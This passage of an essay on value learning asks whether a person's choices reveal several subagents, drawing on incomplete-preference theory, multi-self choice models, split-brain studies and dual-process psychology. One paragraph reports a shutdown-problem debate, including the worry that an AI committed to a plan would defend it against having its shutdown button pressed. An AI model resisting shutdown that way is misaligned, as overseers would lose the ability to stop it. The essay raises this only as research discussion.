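The veto rule fits the smoker badly. Her planning and craving parts rank abstaining, gum and smoking in opposite orders, so any switch among the three is worse for one part. If each part could veto a switch, she would arrive at the terrace without a cigarette and not smoke one there.

### A contract between the members

*Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, withdrew the argument. They withdrew it because a committee that votes on each trade separately misses gains its members could secure by committing in advance, as Wentworth's later *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* summarises.

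To see this with the pizzas, suppose the diner has 30 dinners ahead. At 20 of them the diner will have a mushroom pizza and someone will offer an anchovy one for it. At the other 10 the diner will have anchovy and someone will offer pepperoni. The committee vetoes every one of these trades. But before the dinners start, the members could sign a contract to flip a coin whenever someone offers anchovy for mushroom, accepting on heads, and always to accept pepperoni for anchovy. On average, the results are:

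| | Veto every trade | Contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom dinners | 20 | 10 |
| Anchovy dinners | 10 | 10 |
| Pepperoni dinners | 0 | 10 |
| Pepperoni fan's total | 40 | 50 |
| Anchovy fan's total | 20 | 30 |

The contract doesn't change the expected number of anchovy dinners. It only replaces ten mushroom pizzas with pepperoni ones, which both members already preferred.

Now that the committee has signed the contract, it acts like a single maximiser. Adding the two members' utilities gives mushroom 2, anchovy 2 and pepperoni 4. An agent with those utilities doesn't care whether it swaps mushroom for anchovy, so it may as well flip a coin, and it always swaps anchovy for pepperoni. More generally, if the members can randomise and their contract leaves no way to make them all better off, a single agent maximising some weighted sum of their utilities would be willing to do the same.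 The weights depend on the bargain they strike. Wentworth and Lorell therefore concluded that subagents have reason to merge into one agent with one utility function.

The smoker's parts could make an even simpler agreement, to chew gum on every occasion. That would give the planning part 7 and the craving part 6. If friends are lighting up on half her occasions, abstaining alone and smoking in company gives each part 10 half the time and 0 the rest, an average of 5. Both parts would therefore gain from the agreement, but in a hundred choices she never took gum. Perhaps the utilities are wrong, or there are no such parts. Or perhaps the parts exist but can't make binding agreements, which would be unsurprising if the craving part is active only while someone is lighting up and so can't negotiate at other times. A reason to merge predicts merging only if the parts are able to act on it.

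The argument also assumes that the diner should care about overall odds. The contract never produces a pizza that the diner prefers to the one already on the table. It swaps mushroom for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, and the diner ranks neither pair. Someone could therefore refuse the contract because refusing never leads to a worse pizza on any given evening. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that the odds should decide such conflicts, so that if one gamble offers the same chances of outcomes you prefer, you ought to prefer that gamble. That seems right for the pizzas, since the diner knows in advance that refusing means ten mushroom dinners instead of ten pepperoni ones.

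### Planning ahead with gaps

Thornley replied that the trouble comes from a *myopic veto rule*, under which the agent judges each trade by its immediate result and refuses any that isn't an improvement. Suppose the diner has a mushroom pizza and knows that someone will offer anchovy for it and then pepperoni for the anchovy. The myopic committee vetoes the first trade and keeps the mushroom. A diner who looks ahead can accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni, without forming any preference between anchovy and the other two.

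Even a diner who looks ahead could start with pepperoni, swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for mushroom. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the diner ends up with a worse pizza than the first. Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up the pepperoni, the diner may keep the anchovy but may not swap it for mushroom. Thornley shows that this policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it can foresee both the trades and its own later choices. The policy also makes the agent immune to every money pump aimed at incompleteness.

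Sami Petersen turned this idea into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent sets aside every plan that is unacceptable by its present preferences, then picks any remaining plan that wasn't strictly worse, at an earlier point, than another remaining plan. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The proof doesn't require transitive preferences, only that no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference. Without the earlier comparisons, even an agent that reasons backwards from its last choice to its first can end up with something worse than it could have had.

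If Petersen's diner can use a coin, vetoing all 30 trades is unacceptable, because the contract is better for both members. But several plans remain acceptable. The diner could sign the contract, or it could always accept pepperoni in exchange for anchovy and never give up a mushroom pizza. The second plan would give the pepperoni fan 70 and the anchovy fan 10. The preference gap remains, in that the diner is free to adopt any of the acceptable plans.

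That freedom might not last, because an agent's choices could gradually fill in the gaps in its preferences, a process Wentworth and Petersen call *trammelling*. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs in a setting without chance events if the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes. If it also discovers new outcomes, some gaps may close, but there is a limit. Petersen sorts the options into classes, so that the agent can rank all the options within a class but none across classes. However many choices the agent faces, at least one option from each class remains one the agent might choose. For the diner, pepperoni and mushroom form one class and anchovy another, so the choice between pepperoni and anchovy would stay arbitrary.

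Wentworth objected that this moves all the trammelling to the start, because Petersen's agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen answers that the choice of plan was open when the agent made it. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule has set off, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way. The two were arguing about AI systems that people can shut down. Thornley hopes to build an AI with no preference about when it is shut down, and Wentworth fears that an AI committed to a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button would defend that plan. Thornley grants that agents who avoid money pumps by sticking to plans act as if their preferences were complete, but he argues that his proposal can tolerate this.

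Thornley and Petersen are right that a competent agent can have gaps in its preferences, so even a very capable smoker need not have a single utility function. Wentworth and Lorell are right that a committee which vetoes one trade at a time wastes opportunities, and their original claim fails for that reason. But Wentworth's objection to Petersen matters a great deal for anyone trying to learn values from behaviour, because in a single run, an agent that has gaps but plans well can act just like a maximiser with some set of weights. To detect the gap, an observer would have to watch the agent start afresh many times, find that its choices vary, and check that a small bonus doesn't settle them. An observer can't do this with the smoker, who never starts afresh because she remembers the previous Friday each time.

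### Almost any choices fit some set of selves

Wentworth accepts that his original argument depends mostly on the veto. The same parts would produce quite different behavior under another rule. Suppose the smoker has three parts, which rank her options as abstain–gum–smoke, gum–smoke–abstain and smoke–abstain–gum. If one of them is a dictator, her preferences are complete. If they vote by majority, she prefers abstaining to gum, gum to smoking and smoking to abstaining, a cycle that money pumps exploit. So gaps in a person's preferences are at best a sign of parts with vetoes, and few people seem to settle their inner conflicts by unanimous agreement.

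If the parts do have vetoes, the fewest parts that could produce a set of preferences is called its *order dimension*. This is the smallest number of complete rankings such that the agent prefers *x* to *y* exactly when *x* is above *y* in all of them. Complete preferences have dimension one, and the diner's have dimension two. If someone always likes an extra topping but can't rank one topping against another, the dimension equals the number of toppings.

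The count is only a minimum, and it can be implausibly low. If a person can't rank any of a hundred careers against another, two rankings are enough, any list of the careers and its reverse, because they disagree about every pair of careers. The count also doesn't determine what the members want. If the smoker couldn't rank any of her three options, her preferences would fit two members with the rankings abstain–gum–smoke and smoke–gum–abstain, which would make gum look like a compromise. They would fit equally well with the rankings gum–abstain–smoke and smoke–abstain–gum, where gum is one member's favourite.

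Hidden states make her behaviour even easier to fit. Suppose she pays a pound to swap gum for a cigarette and another pound to swap back. This looks like a cycle, which no veto committee would go through. But an observer who may add hidden states can treat "gum after two swaps" as different from "gum at the start", and the cycle disappears. One member who enjoys swapping would then explain both swaps. Wentworth is right that ruling out cycles strongly constrains behaviour, but only if someone fixes the list of states beforehand.

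Economists have studied the same problem using choices from menus. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look for the smallest number of rankings such that every choice is the best available option according to at least one of them. They prove that with *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough. To do this, they take an option *b* that the person doesn't choose from the full menu and, for every other option, build a ranking with that option first and *b* second. If the person chooses something other than *b*, the ranking headed by that choice explains it. If the person chooses *b*, some other option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking headed by the missing option explains the choice.

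If we ignore the cue, the smoker chooses from three possible pairs and one full menu, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns of choice. Six of them fit a single ranking, and each of the 24 fits some pair of rankings. If *b* is gum, the construction gives abstain–gum–smoke and smoke–gum–abstain, which are exactly the rankings of her planning and craving parts. That pair fits the 16 patterns in which she doesn't take gum from the full menu. So an AI would learn very little from finding that her choices are consistent with a planner and a craver.

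When there are many options, explaining someone's choices with only a few rankings is stronger evidence of a real pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, *N*, grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings falls towards zero. If two rankings explained all of someone's choices among 50 options, that would be a real regularity, but it still might not mean there were two agents. In one of their examples, a customer picks chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Explaining this takes two rankings, but the customer may have one constant taste and infer from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak.

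The number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices can also be smaller than the number of motives behind them. Kalai and colleagues describe someone who does the most moral thing available if it is moral enough, and otherwise does whatever is best for them. This person has two motives, but one ranking reproduces every choice. A compromise between two motives, on the other hand, can require far more than two rankings. A voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale could be balancing two opposed rankings. With 10,000 candidates, Kalai and colleagues' bounds imply that explaining this voter takes more than 9,400 rankings, because their method uses a single ranking to explain each choice and doesn't allow rankings to be balanced against each other.

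Letting the parts combine their preferences would suit that voter better, but the resulting theory is hard to test. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, show that even if a researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine into a decision, the theory typically has no testable implications unless the researcher also limits the number of selves. The smoker's choices also can't rule out parts that act strategically. Bossert and Sprumont (2013), in *Every Choice Function Is Backwards‐Induction Rationalizable*, prove that any pattern of choices from menus could be the outcome of some game in which players move in turn and reason backwards from the end. Li and Tang (2017), in *Every random choice rule is backwards-induction rationalizable*, extend this to people who choose at random.

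### From rankings to parts of a brain

Even a small set of utility functions that fits well doesn't necessarily describe several agents. Danan notes that such a set may be used because a person has multiple selves, is uncertain about her own tastes, or has tastes that an outsider has only partly identified. The mathematics can be the same in all three cases. If the AI's set for the smoker contains one function that favours abstaining and one that favours smoking, she may have two parts, or one part whose wishes the AI hasn't yet worked out. More data might shrink the set to a single function if the AI only lacked information, but not if the conflict is real.

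Wentworth conjectured that brains will rarely evolve to behave like a committee unless they are also built like one. Evolution tends to remove designs that waste resources, as cyclic preferences do. If a brain is made of subagents with vetoes, changing one subagent still leaves a brain without cyclic preferences, while most changes to other designs would introduce them. The contract argument weakens this conjecture considerably, because selection against waste should also favour subagents that merge.

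In the shutdown debate, Wentworth also distinguished *revealed preferences*, which an observer infers from behaviour by assuming some decision rule, from the preferences a system actually uses in its planning. The two may differ, and the distinction applies directly to inferring a person's values. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, since an observer can't tell from choices alone which rule is right.

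Choices can test a completely specified model of a coalition. Suppose the AI commits in advance to a model in which the smoker has two parts, one with the planner's ranking and one with the craver's, and whichever part is in control takes its favourite option. If she then takes gum when all three options are available, that model is wrong. A compromise between the same two parts would explain the gum, so the AI would have learned something about how her parts interact, if she has any.

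## Split-brain patients: two deciders or one

The surest way to find out whether the smoker has parts with goals of their own would be to question each part without the others hearing. Nobody can do that with her, but experimenters have come close with *split-brain patients*. Surgeons cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the brain's hemispheres, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. If each hemisphere then makes its own decisions, a method that looks for one decision algorithm per brain will misdescribe the patient.

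The surgeon van Wagenen performed the first split-brain operations around 1940, on about 28 people, as Schechter (2018) recounts in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*. Akelaitis, the neurologist who examined them, found almost nothing wrong, and a neurophysiologist later joked that the corpus callosum's only demonstrable function was to spread seizures. Van Wagenen probably hadn't cut all the way through the corpus callosum, and Akelaitis used ordinary clinical tests, which patients could pass using either hemisphere.

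In the 1950s, Roger Sperry and Ronald Myers found a better method in animal experiments. They cut both the corpus callosum and the place where the optic nerves cross, so that each eye sent signals only to the hemisphere on its own side. An animal could then learn to choose Os over Xs with its left eye open and Xs over Os with its right eye open, without the two tasks interfering with each other.

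The animal presumably wanted the same reward with either eye, but each hemisphere had learned a different way to get it. An observer who saw only its choices would therefore conclude that its preference flipped when the experimenter moved the eye patch, much as the smoker's flips when her friends light up. The experiment is evidence of two learners, which could still share one set of values. Much of the later research on people has the same limitation.

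### Asking one hemisphere at a time

Surgeons don't cut human patients' optic nerves, so experimenters choose which hemisphere sees a picture by where they show it. The patient stares at a dot in the middle of a screen, and anything on one side of the dot goes to the opposite hemisphere. The picture appears for about a tenth of a second, which is too short for the patient to look towards it. Each hemisphere also feels the opposite hand and mostly controls it. In most people, only the left hemisphere can produce speech.

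In one of Sperry's experiments, a patient saw a dollar sign on the left and a question mark on the right. He said he had seen a question mark. Then, with his eyes closed, he drew a dollar sign with his left hand. When the experimenter asked what he had drawn, he answered without hesitation that it was a question mark. In Fernandez (2025), *New findings in split-brain science*, the neuroscientist Michael Miller describes a similar test using touch. A patient with a comb in their left hand and their eyes closed can't say what they are holding, but will run it through their hair if told to use it.

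Sometimes the hemispheres interfere with each other. Bill Jenkins, who had the operation in 1962, scored zero on a test of arranging coloured blocks into patterns when he used both hands. Michael Gazzaniga, then Sperry's student, and the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen persuaded the examiner to let Jenkins try with only his left hand, and he did well.

### The interpreter

Patients often explain what their left hand has done, even though the speaking left hemisphere never received the information behind the action. In the best-known demonstration, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. The patient then chose matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw goes with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga called the process that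 produces such explanations the *interpreter* and located it in the left hemisphere.

*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar moment with a patient called TJ. With her right hand, she couldn't even arrange four blocks in a square, and after some effort she said something was wrong with her vision. With her left hand, she then quickly made most of the patterns. Her vision was fine, but the explanation must have seemed reasonable to her.

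This is a problem for a machine that learns values from what people say about themselves. If the smoker says on Saturday that she smoked because she'd had a stressful week, she may be reporting the real cause or making up a plausible one. Patients don't always invent a story, though. Schechter notes that they may also say they don't know why they drew the dollar sign, or that they drew it by mistake. An invented reason also doesn't prove that a second agent made the choice, because a person could just as well invent one for a reflex.

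### What P.S. wanted

The neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued that a split brain isn't a split mind unless each half has its own way of assigning values to events and setting goals. Whether each half does is almost exactly the question that matters for value learning. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977) tried to answer it in *A Divided Mind*, with a boy called P.S. who had split-brain surgery in January 1976. P.S. was unusual because his right hemisphere understood a lot of language. It couldn't produce speech, but he could use it to spell answers with Scrabble letters.

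The examiner asked each question aloud with the key word missing, as in "Would you spell the name of your favorite blank?", and then flashed the missing word to the right hemisphere. P.S. couldn't say what the word was, which confirmed that his left hemisphere hadn't seen it. But he spelled answers, mostly with his left hand:

| Question | Answer from the right hemisphere |
| --- | --- |
| Who are you? | Paul |
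| Favourite girl | Liz (his girlfriend) |
| Favourite hobby | Car |
| What is tomorrow? | Sunday |
| Mood | Good |
| Job he would pick | Automobile race |

When he answered aloud, he often said he would be a draftsman. Shortly after the test, he again said, "Oh, be a draftsman, I guess."

The two famous job answers are weak evidence of two sets of values. The examiner asked the right hemisphere what job P.S. would pick if he had his choice, but asked him aloud what he would like to do for a living. Many boys with intact brains would answer "racing driver" to the first question and something more sensible to the second. LeDoux and colleagues also report only one such answer from the right hemisphere, so it's hard to know how stable it was.

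LeDoux and colleagues tested values more systematically by having P.S. rate words. In the first test, he saw each of 16 words with one hemisphere or the other and pointed to a number from 1 (good) to 7 (bad). Many ratings differed between the hemispheres, and the right hemisphere's were consistently closer to "bad". The researchers compare this to the right hemisphere being in a bad mood.

But a uniformly worse mood wouldn't change what P.S. chose. If the left hemisphere rates Liz 1 and cars 2, and the right rates Liz 3 and cars 4, both still put Liz first. Adding the same amount to every number in a utility function changes neither the ranking of options nor preferences between gambles. The hemispheres' ratings could be evidence of different preferences only if the gap between them varied from word to word.

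About a month later, P.S. rated 16 words of personal significance on a five-point scale from "like very much" to "dislike very much". This time the hemispheres gave the same rating for 12 of the words, including Liz, home, school and church. Three others differed by a single point. One of these was drafting, and despite its answer about the car race, the right hemisphere rated it *higher* than the left did. The only large gap was for "dope", which the right hemisphere rated on the "like" side and the left on the "dislike" side, three points apart.

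That last result looks a lot like the smoker's case, with one system that wants the drug and another that doesn't, but it rests on one word from one day. If the ratings are right, P.S. had two evaluators whose values mostly agreed, which isn't surprising after a lifetime of the same experiences. An AI that served him would rarely have needed to know how many sets of values he had, except on questions about drugs and perhaps his career.

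LeDoux and colleagues observed that P.S. was calm and likeable on the day when his hemispheres' ratings matched, and hyperactive and aggressive on the day when they clashed. They suggest that each hemisphere could detect the other's emotions and that the mismatch made him anxious. But with only two days to compare, a bad day could just as easily have caused both his aggression and the clash in ratings.

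They claim only that the case shows what can exist in a right hemisphere, and no other split-brain patient at the time gave comparable evidence. P.S. had also had seizures from a focus on the left side of his brain since he was about two, which may be why his right hemisphere had so much language. The lack of evidence from other patients could mean that their right hemispheres had no goals, or only that nobody could ask them about goals. *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) cites a study by Sperry and others in which patients' emotional and evaluative responses to pictures were of about the same quality from either hemisphere. So right hemispheres with less language than P.S.'s can probably still evaluate things, though this doesn't show that they evaluate them differently from left hemispheres.

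### Signs of a single decider

Outside the laboratory, split-brain patients mostly behave like anyone else, which Bogen called their "social ordinariness". They hold jobs, drive and report feeling the same as before surgery. The exceptions tend to involve the left hand, which may unbutton a shirt while the patient is trying to button it, or take things off a supermarket shelf that the patient doesn't intend to buy. These conflicts are the most natural evidence for two deciders in daily life, but they are most common soon after surgery. Schechter also points out that nobody has systematically observed these patients' daily lives in much detail.

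Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) also challenged the classic findings in the laboratory, with tests on two patients. The University of Amsterdam's *Split brain does not lead to split consciousness* (2017) describes one test, in which the patients had to indicate whether an object had appeared on a screen and where. According to the textbooks, a patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand, and to something on the right only with the right hand or in words. These patients could respond to either side with either hand or in words, but they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

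Twelve researchers from both sides of the dispute, including Pinto and his critic Lukas Volz, reviewed the evidence together. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) describe one patient who was better at matching pictures when they appeared on the left, and better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. It made no difference which hand he used or whether he spoke. They discuss three ways in which a divided brain could respond like this:

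- *Subcortical links.* The operation leaves deeper connections between the two sides of the brain intact. These could carry some information across, such as where a flash appeared.
- *Same-side control.* Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, although more over the upper arm than the fingers. The hemisphere that saw the picture might move either hand.
- *Cross-cueing.* A movement started by one hemisphere gives the other a clue. Even a tiny twitch of the eyes or face could reveal where something appeared.

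Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, describe a clear case of something like cross-cueing. The patient L.B. could name numbers from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer to name larger ones. He admitted to counting silently until one of the numbers "stood out". Pinto's group had objected that cross-cueing should slow responses, and that their own patient's hand responses were about equally fast whether or not he would have needed it. Volz and colleagues answered that this patient had had years of practice, and that Pinto's group hadn't published response times for his spoken answers.

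The number of deciders we should count depends on the explanation. If subcortical links give both hemispheres the same information and lead to one response, it is reasonable to describe a single decider with some gaps in its knowledge. Cross-cueing looks more like two deciders cooperating. Same-side control also allows for two, because each hemisphere could at times control either hand. Volz and colleagues report that when the patient J.W. saw "hot" with one hemisphere and "dog" with the other, his left hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. Each hemisphere apparently controlled the same hand in turn, so what one hand does may result from more than one decision.

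Newer results haven't settled the matter. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (March 2026), Miller reported that his team gave Pinto's task to some patients from a new group in Germany while tracking their eyes, and found no sign of unified control. De Haan still defended a single agent, saying that his patients responded equally well with either hand or in words even when they were highly confident of having seen the picture.

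Time since surgery may explain some of the difference. The German patients with a complete cut in Bekir and colleagues' study had undergone surgery between six months and three years earlier, and Pinto's patients many years earlier. The University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* (2025) summarises a paper in which Schechter notes that one of the two classic kinds of dissociation in behaviour becomes rarer and milder with time. If patients learn to coordinate, the interaction rule between their hemispheres changes over the years after the operation.

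### A test of free choice

De Haan and colleagues agreed that the evidence was insufficient to say whether a split brain contains one conscious agent or two. They proposed a more direct test. The patient would freely choose one of four options and signal the choice by imagining something specific. A scanner would read the imagined content from each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres decided independently, they should often choose different options. The test uses imagination instead of hand responses because both hemispheres can influence the same hand.

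Suppose a patient makes 40 choices. If each hemisphere picks at random and independently, they should match about ten times. One decider should produce nearly 40 matches, apart from scanning errors. But two deciders could also match because they like the same things. If each independently picks its favourite 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and they have the same favourite, the chance of a match is

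0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52,

which gives about 21 matches. If both always pick their shared favourite, they will match every time and look exactly like one decider.

To count deciders, then, the experimenter should offer options the patient doesn't care about, such as four arbitrary numbers. Counting sets of values requires options the patient does care about, such as jobs or cigarettes. A patient's two hemispheres could fail to coordinate on a number and still give the same answer about every job.

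Nobody appears to have run the test on split-brain patients yet. The closest step is a task intended for future use with them, presented in *Splitting Mental Imagery* (Bekir, Santander and colleagues, 2026). A tennis racket or a house appears on one side of the screen for 120 milliseconds, and the person then imagines playing tennis or walking through their home. In 25 healthy people, scans showed activity in the expected areas, though its strength varied between people and between the two sides of the screen. Because people are currently told what to imagine, the task could show whether each hemisphere can follow an instruction, but not whether each makes its own choice.

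### One centimetre of fibres

One of the German patients, B.T., was meant to have a complete cut. The surgeon stopped early because an artery was becoming congested, and left about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, in a part called the splenium. Since the splenium mainly links the visual areas, Bekir and colleagues expected B.T. to share sights between his hemispheres but not touch or language. They compared him with three patients who had a complete cut:

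| Task | B.T. | N.R. | TJ | L.J. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Say how many fingers appear on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Locate a touch with the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

B.T. showed no disconnection on any task. The other three patients did well when one hemisphere could handle the whole task and much worse when it had to use information from the other. The examiners ran few trials, partly because they stopped when patients became frustrated, and a score like 0 of 3 is weak evidence by itself. TJ's touch results are the most convincing, because she always located a touch with the same hand but almost never with the other.

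In October 2025, Santander, Bekir and colleagues reported the same contrast in brain scans in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Patients with a partial cut kept widespread coordination between the hemispheres, even with only a centimetre of the corpus callosum left, while a complete cut severely disrupted it. The researchers suspect that B.T.'s brain reorganised in the six years after his surgery. But nobody tested him soon after the operation, so he may never have had a disconnection. Other researchers found specific disconnections in some similar patients they tested within a few months of surgery.

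This suggests that unity doesn't fall in proportion to the number of fibres a surgeon cuts. But the tasks measured whether information crossed between the hemispheres, not what B.T. wanted. The P.S. experiment would also be hard to repeat with him, because if a word shown on the left quickly becomes available to both hemispheres, researchers can't get an answer from only one. The method can detect two sets of values only when the hemispheres don't share the question, so the lack of such findings in connected brains isn't evidence that they have only one set.

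Brain scans can make two agents look like one. Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2026), in *Exogenously-driven interhemispheric functional synchrony in the split-brain*, scanned eight patients, six of them with a complete cut, at rest and during 15 minutes of films. Activity in the two hemispheres rose and fell together more during the films, even when the hemispheres had no direct connection, because both were responding to the same film. Brain activity in two people watching a film together would also synchronise, so an AI that took synchrony as a sign of one decider could merge two that merely share their surroundings. The causal model that Ku's method begins with would help, because it also specifies what each hemisphere would do if only the other one saw the film.

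### Experience, decisions and values

Most of the philosophical debate is about experience. A *stream of consciousness* is a set of experiences that someone has together, like the taste of coffee and the noise of the café. When a patient sees "key" on the left and "ring" on the right, he seems to experience each word but gives no sign of experiencing both together. That suggests two streams, and Volz and colleagues think the overall evidence supports a separate stream in the right hemisphere.

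Bayne thinks the argument has force but rejects its conclusion. Most patients can combine some information from both sides, such as the relative size and motion of objects, which would be hard to explain if they had two completely separate streams of consciousness. He prefers a *switch model*, on which the patient has a single stream at every moment. In Schechter's description of this kind of account, the stream moves between the hemispheres. The patient is aware of "key" at one moment and "ring" at another, but never has two separate experiences at once.

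In 1971, Thomas Nagel suggested that there may be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient. Michael Lockwood later developed a more precise version, *partial unity*, in which two experiences can each be unified with a third but not with each other. The patient might experience "key" along with a feeling of hunger, and "ring" along with that same feeling, but never "key" along with "ring". This fits the mixed evidence well. Bayne objects that we can't coherently conceive of having such a mind. He admits that not everyone shares this intuition, and in the 2021 paper *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, Schechter and Bayne allow that a split-brain patient's consciousness may be partially unified.

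How many agents make a split-brain patient's decisions is a separate question. Schechter argues in the 2018 book that a split-brain patient has two minds, each an intentional agent, but is still one person. The argument rests partly on self-consciousness, because neither agent recognises the other as someone else and both identify with the same person. For example, when P.S.'s right hemisphere was asked "Who are you?", it answered with the name he used for his whole self. Other philosophers argue that a patient's parts have to act as one agent because they share one body. Schechter and Bayne conclude that it's unclear whether Pinto's patient is a single agent, because nobody knows how his hemispheres coordinate and people disagree about what being a single agent involves.

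Value learning needs more than a count of the patient's streams of consciousness, because the number of streams may not match the number of sets of values. If the switch model is right, the patient has one stream, but the values behind his choices could still change when it changes sides. He would be much like the smoker, with a single life and a rule for who is in control. Two streams could also share a single set of values, as they very nearly do if we take P.S.'s second test at face value. The trained animals, too, seem to have had two systems that decided differently while wanting the same thing.

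Partial unity is also easier to accept for values than for experiences. Even if Bayne is right that we can't conceive of partly joined experiences, we can easily conceive of two deciders who agree about Liz and disagree about drugs, just as married people often share some values and not others. An AI could record the shared values once and keep separate entries only where the two deciders differ. This would make its description shorter and show exactly where it needs an aggregation rule.

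### What the surgery says about an intact brain

In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan argued that every person has two minds, one per hemisphere, partly because some people had lost most of a hemisphere and carried on reasonably well. Split-brain research gives this idea some appeal. If P.S. had two evaluators after his operation, perhaps he had them before, and the surgery only revealed them. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a theoretical paper from 2026, takes a partly similar view and treats the unity of the mind as only apparent, even in an intact brain.

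It's more likely that the operation changes how many deciders there are. According to Miller, an intact corpus callosum has about 250 million fibres. A description of an intact brain as two deciders would therefore have to include an enormous number of signals between them, and much of what either one did would depend on the other. A complete cut removes most of these signals, which makes the two-decider description far simpler even if nothing inside either hemisphere changes. The case of B.T. suggests that a centimetre of fibres can be enough, at least given time, to keep the hemispheres working as one.

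Dividing a person into hemispheres also doesn't explain most inner conflicts. The smoker's planner and craver want different things, whereas P.S.'s hemispheres were much alike, with the same girlfriend, Liz, and the same interest in cars. There is little reason to expect that cutting the smoker's corpus callosum would leave the planner on one side and the craver on the other. Each hemisphere would probably have both the craving on Friday and the wish on Saturday to be rid of it.

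## Fast and slow thinking, habit and planning

*Dual-process theories* in psychology divide the mind by kind of thinking rather than by hemisphere. They hold that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive, the other slow and deliberate. The smoker seems to fit these theories well, since she lights up on Friday without thinking but resolved to quit after a good deal of thought. If each way of thinking had its own values, the AI would have found its two subagents.

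Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) popularized the division of thinking into two systems. System 1 gives the answer to 2 + 2, and System 2 works out 17 × 24. Kahneman warned that neither system is an actual thing in the brain, but others have put the division more strongly. Evans wrote in *In two minds* that such theories "essentially posit two minds in one brain", one evolutionarily old and shared with other animals, the other recent and distinctively human.

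### Features that come apart

Two-system theories usually describe fast thinking as unconscious, automatic, effortless and prone to bias, and slow thinking as conscious, controlled, effortful and correct. The main objection is that these features don't reliably occur together. Sotala (2019), in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, summarises some counterexamples from the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh. A skilled typist starts typing intentionally but doesn't consciously monitor each keystroke. Suppose, too, that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents (it costs 5), and no experimental manipulation has made people think of a different wrong answer first. So the first answer is uncontrollable but also intentional, because it only comes to mind if someone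 is trying to solve the puzzle. The four features Melnikoff and Bargh consider could combine in 16 ways, but a strict two-system theory allows only two.

Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, conceded much of this. Stanovich had introduced the labels System 1 and System 2, but both now rejected them for suggesting that exactly two systems lie behind the two kinds of thinking. They used "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead, and kept only a few defining features. Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. It also involves *cognitive decoupling*, the ability to imagine something without confusing it with reality. Type 1 processing runs on its own and doesn't need working memory. Speed, bias and the rest typically accompany one type or the other but don't define it. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary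 on their paper, argued that their revised theory resembled the single-process theory they opposed.

The features that define fast and slow thinking have nothing to do with goals. Someone who adds up a bill in her head and then checks it on paper has used two processes, but she wanted the right total both times.

Dual-process theories offer candidate rules for how fast and slow processes interact. On some accounts, both run at once and compete. Evans and Stanovich, like Kahneman, hold that a fast process supplies a default response, and slower reasoning may or may not intervene. On that account, the smoker would light up unless she stopped to think.

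The psychologist Wim De Neys has since questioned what each type of thinking does. His *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023) argues that people often reach the correct answer to a reasoning problem intuitively, so no kind of answer comes only from slow thinking. In his model, people start to deliberate when competing intuitions are about equally strong, and stop when one becomes clearly stronger. The smoker's wish to abstain could therefore be just as quick and automatic as her craving. If so, an AI that divided her into fast and slow thinking would class both as fast and miss the conflict between them.

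Sotala argues that Type 2 processing largely consists of Type 1 processes chained together through working memory. To work out 17 × 24, someone might see that 10 × 24 is 240, hold that number in mind, find that 7 × 24 is 168, and add the two to get 408. The individual steps can be nearly automatic, but the whole calculation is slow because the person has to hold each result and pass it on. Sotala suggests a similar breakdown for almost all of ten examples of System 2 taken from Kahneman, which range from bracing for a starting gun to parking in a narrow space. He also quotes Evans, who came to think of Type 2 systems as "ad hoc committees" that form to deal with one problem and then disband.

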